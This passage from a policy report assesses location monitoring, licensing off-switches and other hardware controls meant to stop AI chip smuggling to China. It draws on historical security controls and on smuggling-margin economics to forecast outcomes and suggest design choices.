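In another respect the percentage is too favorable, because every GPU counted belongs to a customer who agreed to monitoring, and smugglers are unlikely to agree. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, more than the minimum number Nvidia says the tool now covers. The new requirement should bring in some reluctant companies, but it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. A smuggler can avoid it by setting up a company that claims to need servers for its own research, or by buying through an American company. The $160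 million smuggling network that US prosecutors broke up used a company in Texas.

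## Which past outcomes carry over to AI chips

Failed security controls are better documented than successful ones, because failures attract researchers, journalists and lawyers. A forecast for AI chips based only on cracked DVDs, leaked boot keys and forged attestations could therefore be too pessimistic. Four controls have mostly worked: the chips in payment cards, the sealed modules that hold banks' keys, the activation locks on phones and the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

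### Controls that mostly worked

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A card's chip holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless for the next one. In October 2015, US merchants without chip readers became liable for counterfeit payments, which gave them a strong reason to install the readers (Guia 2018, in *Visa*). Visa (2019) reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% from its September 2015 level at merchants with chip readers, and 62% across all merchants.

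The difference between those two figures suggests that some of the fraud moved to merchants without readers. Suppose merchants with readers had suffered 80% of the fraud at the start, in line with their share of US storefronts in 2019. For every $100 of initial fraud, their losses would have fallen from $80 to about $10. The total fell to $38, so losses at the other merchants would have risen from $20 to about $28.

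European regulators found a similar shift after they required stronger proof of identity for electronic payments. The requirement still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, according to EBA (2025), but criminals increasingly trick people into making payments themselves. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reported that customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, mainly because of these scams.

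Phone locks also had a measured effect on theft. In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops a thief from erasing an iPhone and setting it up again without the owner's password. In the first five months of 2014, robberies of Apple products in New York City fell by 19% from the same months of 2013, and thefts from the person fell by 29%, according to New York's attorney general. Those crimes fell by 10% and 18% overall in the city, so the lock probably explains only part of the drop. But robberies and thefts of Samsung phones, which lacked a similar lock for much of that time, rose by more than 40%.

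The lock did not end phone theft, because a locked phone still contains valuable parts. London police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024. The Financial Times traced some stolen iPhones to Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen. Dealers in the same market now offer banned Nvidia servers, according to *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026).

Nobody has published comparable figures for bank security modules. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from one such module, the IBM 4758, without opening its case. They used a sequence of permitted commands and a circuit board that cost about $1,000. IBM then changed the software.

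In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for US nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have used in a war. Engineers put the locks deep inside the weapons, and some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Nobody is known to have detonated a weapon without permission. But guards and fences also protected the weapons, and there is no public record of a serious attempt to defeat a lock, so the absence of unauthorized detonations is weak evidence that the locks are strong.

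| Control | Who would want to defeat it | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-card chip | A thief with copied card data | The bank refuses the payment |
| Bank security module | An intruder or dishonest employee | The module keeps its keys secret |
| Phone activation lock | A thief or a buyer of stolen phones | The phone cannot be set up |
| Nuclear weapon lock | Anyone who seizes the weapon | The weapon cannot be armed |
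| Location check on an AI chip | The chip's owner, if it is smuggling | The chip keeps working, and somebody may investigate |
| Operating licence on an AI chip | An owner without a licence | The chip slows down or stops |

The device's rightful owner wants each of the four established controls to work, so none of them is a control function in the sense used here. They show that security hardware does not always fail, but they are weak evidence about hardware that restricts its owner. Better evidence comes from the control functions that lasted, such as the Xbox One's copy protection and the device checks of streaming services. Like the four established controls, these could block something the user wanted, whereas a location check does not block anything.

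### Backlash will come from governments and companies

Protest worked when opponents learned of a control early and could withhold something the company behind it needed. Intel needed PC buyers when it dropped its processor serial number, and Google needed other browser makers when it proposed Web Environment Integrity. GrapheneOS users had no such leverage over their banks.

Households do not own AI servers, so AI chips are unlikely to cause the kind of public anger that Sony BMG faced. The likely opponents are governments, chip makers and large customers, who have far more leverage than households. China summoned Nvidia before any location check was compulsory. The Chip Security Act lost some of its strictest requirements after trade associations objected in a letter, although nobody has shown that the letter caused the change.

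Lost sales in China would be poor evidence of a backlash against location checks, because Chinese companies have other reasons to leave Nvidia. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that US permission to sell the H200 there did not appear to alter China's effort to develop its own AI chips. In December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. Shortages and export bans explain that shift better than monitoring does.

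Buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe are a better test. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asked whether measures like those in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in US technology. So far these buyers seem more likely to complain than to leave. Nvidia will probably still require non-US neoclouds to use its monitoring tool at the end of 2027. This forecast would be less likely to hold if a large buyer outside China publicly cancelled an order because of the tool.

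### Circumvention will start with the cheapest method

Once one person decrypted a film, everyone else could get a copy. Altering an AI chip unlocks only that chip, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips may have to alter all of them.

A method of altering chips can still spread. Anyone with the right card could install the driver that removed Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the driver was a file. Extracting a key with laboratory equipment, by contrast, takes skilled work on each machine. The "break once, break everywhere" problem is therefore much worse for a check that exists only in software than for one that requires an attacker to open every chip.

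Models trained on altered chips are files too. If a government wants to limit another country's total computing power, each altered chip undermines that goal only slightly. If it wants to stop anyone from training one especially dangerous model, a single unlocked cluster could defeat the control, because the model could then be copied and shared like a film. Petrie's 10,000-chip threshold for off-switches works for the second goal only while training a dangerous model takes more than 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically used clusters on the scale of 100,000 H100s, but better training methods could lower the number needed.

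AI chips may also face stronger attackers than games consoles did. A state can buy chips just to take them apart, employ professional chip designers, and keep a successful method secret. Petrie also considers a state that interferes with a chip's design or manufacture. He proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

Smugglers have no reason to start with anything as difficult as forging replies to location checks. Through 2028, most of the chip-smuggling cases that US prosecutors bring will probably involve false customers, false shipping papers or unmonitored chips, and few will involve forged replies. Several cases with forged replies from hundreds of chips would prove this prediction wrong. A licensing mechanism that shut down unlicensed chips would give owners a stronger reason to attack it. If Nvidia introduced one in firmware alone,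 its earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining suggests that a working bypass would appear within two years.

### Lock-in depends on who approves the customer

Security features created lock-in when one key holder controlled access to something that owners or developers already depended on. Apple controlled access to customers' protected songs, and Linux needed Microsoft's signature to start on new PCs with default settings. Nvidia's hold over its customers comes mostly from other causes, such as its fast chips and the large amount of software written for them.

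Monitoring could add to that hold. If the Commerce Department began to favour licence applicants in Malaysia who use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a Malaysian data centre that switched to another chip maker would lose its established way of satisfying the department. Nvidia also supplies the reference values for its own chips, so nobody else can fully check them without its help. It already influences whom its partners serve. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers.

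Chinese companies are moving away from Nvidia and have a growing domestic industry to supply them. In April, The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% and reported that Huawei and others were trying to take more of it. Companies elsewhere are less free to switch. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules. The bureau also wants customers to accept monitoring, and its warning makes it riskier for them to leave Nvidia instead.

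By the end of 2028, at least one published US licence condition or exemption will probably mention location monitoring, and Nvidia will probably run the main tool for monitoring the location of its own chips. The first prediction will be wrong if the Commerce Department keeps monitoring out of its licensing rules, and the second if the department approves an independent system that customers widely use.

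### Coverage gaps are the safest forecast

Past gaps persisted because old devices stayed useful or because a rule covered the wrong thing. Both conditions hold for AI chips. Nvidia has already sold millions of GPUs that its tool does not monitor, and location checks cannot identify who is renting a chip.

Shortages also keep old chips in use. Tom's Hardware reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that Chinese buyers were paying up to $82,000 for servers built around the five-year-old A100, about three times the price in late 2025. If export controls make new chips scarce, buyers may keep older ones longer than Petrie and Aarne expected.

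Closing one gap in export controls can send more chips through another. The November rule on remote access covered rented chips that would have passed a location check. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have since offered thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Two of Stan's sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Some of these chips may now go to smugglers. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* pointed out that a smuggler can set up a shell company within hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. Such a company could accept monitoring, pass the first few checks, and then disconnect its servers and ship them.

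At the end of 2027 Fleet Intelligence will probably still cover less than 10% of the data-centre GPUs Nvidia has sold, compared with about 1% now. This forecast could be wrong if Nvidia extends the requirement to all its foreign customers or to the large American cloud companies.

### When smuggling still pays

A control deters a smuggler who resells chips only if:

cost of defeating the control per chip + expected penalty per chip > profit margin per chip

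Prices for eight-GPU servers in China suggest how much the margin has changed:

- In July 2025 DIGITIMES reported prices of $420,000 to $490,000 for a server with B200 chips, about 50% above the standard price. At the midpoint, the margin was about $19,000 per chip.
- In mid-2026 a B300 server cost about $1.1 million in China and $400,000 in the United States, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The margin was $87,500 per chip.
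- In November 2026 Shalev relayed Washington Post figures of $3 million to $3.4 million in China and $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Using the midpoints, the margin was about $331,000 per chip.

These margins exclude the cost of shipping, intermediaries and bribes. The November figure also uses asking prices, and actual sales may be rare or at lower prices. 方 reported that Shenzhen dealers had run out of B300 servers. Renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour at the end of November, so the $400,000 that a Chinese dealer wanted for one chip would have covered more than six years of rental at that rate.

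Suppose being caught costs a smuggler $150,000 per chip in fines and lost business. This amount is realistic because US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $137,500 per chip for a $550,000 server. The example assumes that the smuggler keeps the margin, because a location check usually detects a diversion after the buyer has paid. The chances of being caught are also assumptions.

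| Control | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Cost to defeat | Total per chip | Margins it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no checking | 2% | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | None |
| Location reports, occasional inspections | 15% | $22,500 | $0 | $22,500 | $19,000 |
| Location reports, frequent inspections | 60% | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 | $19,000 and $87,500 |
| Off-switch, defeated on 10,000 chips for $1 billion | 15% | $22,500 | $100,000 | $122,500 | $19,000 and $87,500 |
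| Off-switch, same method used on 100,000 chips | 15% | $22,500 | $10,000 | $32,500 | $19,000 |

A smuggler can defeat an AI chip's location report at no cost by disconnecting the chip. In July 2025, reporting would have been enough to deter smugglers if they had a 13% chance of being caught. By mid-2026, the chance would have had to be 58%. At the November prices, no chance is high enough, because even certain punishment would cost smugglers less than their margin. Prison could change that for smugglers whom US prosecutors can reach, but many smugglers are in China.

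The $1 billion in the off-switch rows is the budget of the secret project that Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist. The attacker would spend most of that money finding a way to defeat the off-switch, so the cost per chip falls as they unlock more chips. To deter smuggling of 10,000 chips at the November margin, the off-switch would have to cost more than $3 billion to defeat. Petrie suggests putting several different kinds of security block in each chip, so that one discovery would not defeat them all.

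Successful enforcement also raises the reward for the smugglers who remain. *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reported in April that prices had nearly doubled as a crackdown reduced the black-market supply, though strong demand also contributed. High prices are still a partial success for export controls. At the fivefold to sixfold markup reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026), a Chinese buyer gets about a fifth or a sixth as many chips for the same money. Better Chinese chips would lower the price of smuggled ones. Reporting might then deter smugglers again, but export controls would also matter less.

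Reporting can deter violations only if people follow up the leads. Shalev reported in November that the Commerce Department had assigned export-control investigators to its secretary's security detail, which would make detection less likely however good the technology was. The formula also doesn't cover a state that wants chips for its own use, because such a state isn't trying to make a profit and won't pay an American fine.

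### Design choices that could improve the odds

An independent operator, which CSET recommended, would make the reports more credible. Browser makers could punish certificate authorities without losing sales, but Nvidia would be reporting its own customers. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia is looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer, who will answer to Huang and the board. That officer would still work for Nvidia.

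Another incentive, used with payment cards, is to charge losses to the company that can prevent them. The number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, after liability shifted in this way. An export rule could similarly make sellers pay for chips that customers cannot account for. Sellers would then investigate buyers more carefully, though some might refuse honest customers in countries with unreliable networks.

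Sharing the authority to sign licences would protect against both theft and abuse. Since 2010, the internet's domain name system has required at least three of seven key-holders from different countries to take part before anyone can use its master key at either of two secure sites. Suppose five governments hold shares of a chip-licensing key and any three can sign. If each has an independent 2% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that a thief gets three is about 0.008%. But any three governments could also stop every chip by refusing to sign.

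Strong evidence supports using public logs. They exposed certificates that Symantec had improperly issued, while Secure Boot, which has no such logs, left 11 faulty shims trusted for years. A chip could reject any firmware update or new licensing rule that lacks a signed timestamp from a public log. Buyers would then know about every rule that applied to their chips. The logs should leave out individual chips' locations, because that information is commercially sensitive and would help thieves.

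Keys need a replacement plan before the first chip is sold. The managers of the domain name system replaced its master key in October 2018 with few problems, after a year's delay because some servers were not ready. Microsoft had a much harder time replacing its boot certificates in 2026. Petrie's off-switches don't allow keys to be replaced, so it matters more that he uses separate keys for different batches. If 14 million chips came in batches of 100,000, one stolen key would expose 0.7% of them. Petrie also describes an alternative block with enough one-time memory for about 2,000 licences, or one a day for five years. The A100s now in demand in China are already that old, so chips with this memory could run out of licences while still valuable.

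The evidence is weakest for legal limits on what these mechanisms may be used for, although the need for such limits is clear. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers could use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming GPUs. That would resemble Lexmark's attempt to protect its toner sales with copyright law.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say its purpose is already narrow. According to CAIS Action Fund, companies would keep the location data, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the Act does not limit what Nvidia can demand in its own contracts, and Nvidia now offers its tool for government audits. A future Congress could also widen the Act. Collecting less data would be a more dependable limit. CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets owners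 prove their chips are outside China without having to reveal exactly where they are.

### Would purpose-built hardware arrive too late?

Hardware designed to resist a hostile owner could make a control harder to defeat, but it may take many years to spread. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between about 2032 and 2037, given enough money and the chip makers' cooperation. Adding tamper-evident parts to existing servers could move that up to between 2029 and 2033. The forecast described these dates as feasible rather than likely, and said that work on flexible guarantees had stalled.

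This is a good argument for using existing parts to report location now, but a weaker one for building an off-switch from them. Location checks are cheap, and a failed report mostly takes up an inspector's time. An off-switch would give buyers abroad a strong reason to object, yet an attacker might need to defeat only one check per chip. Petrie has proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option, but acknowledges that it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. In an emergency, a government might accept that risk, especially if inspectors could enter the data centres.

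Temporary measures tend to last, however. Banks put magnetic stripes on cards in the 1970s, and although the card networks published the chip standard in the mid-1990s, Mastercard does not expect to remove the last stripes until 2033. Browser makers avoided a similar delay with web certificates by announcing when maximum lifetimes would shorten and rejecting certificates that exceeded the limits. The Commerce Department could do the same by accepting software checks only for chips exported before a fixed date and requiring tamper-evident hardware after that. Chip makers would have a reason to start the slower hardware work now, but only if they believed the department would enforce the date.
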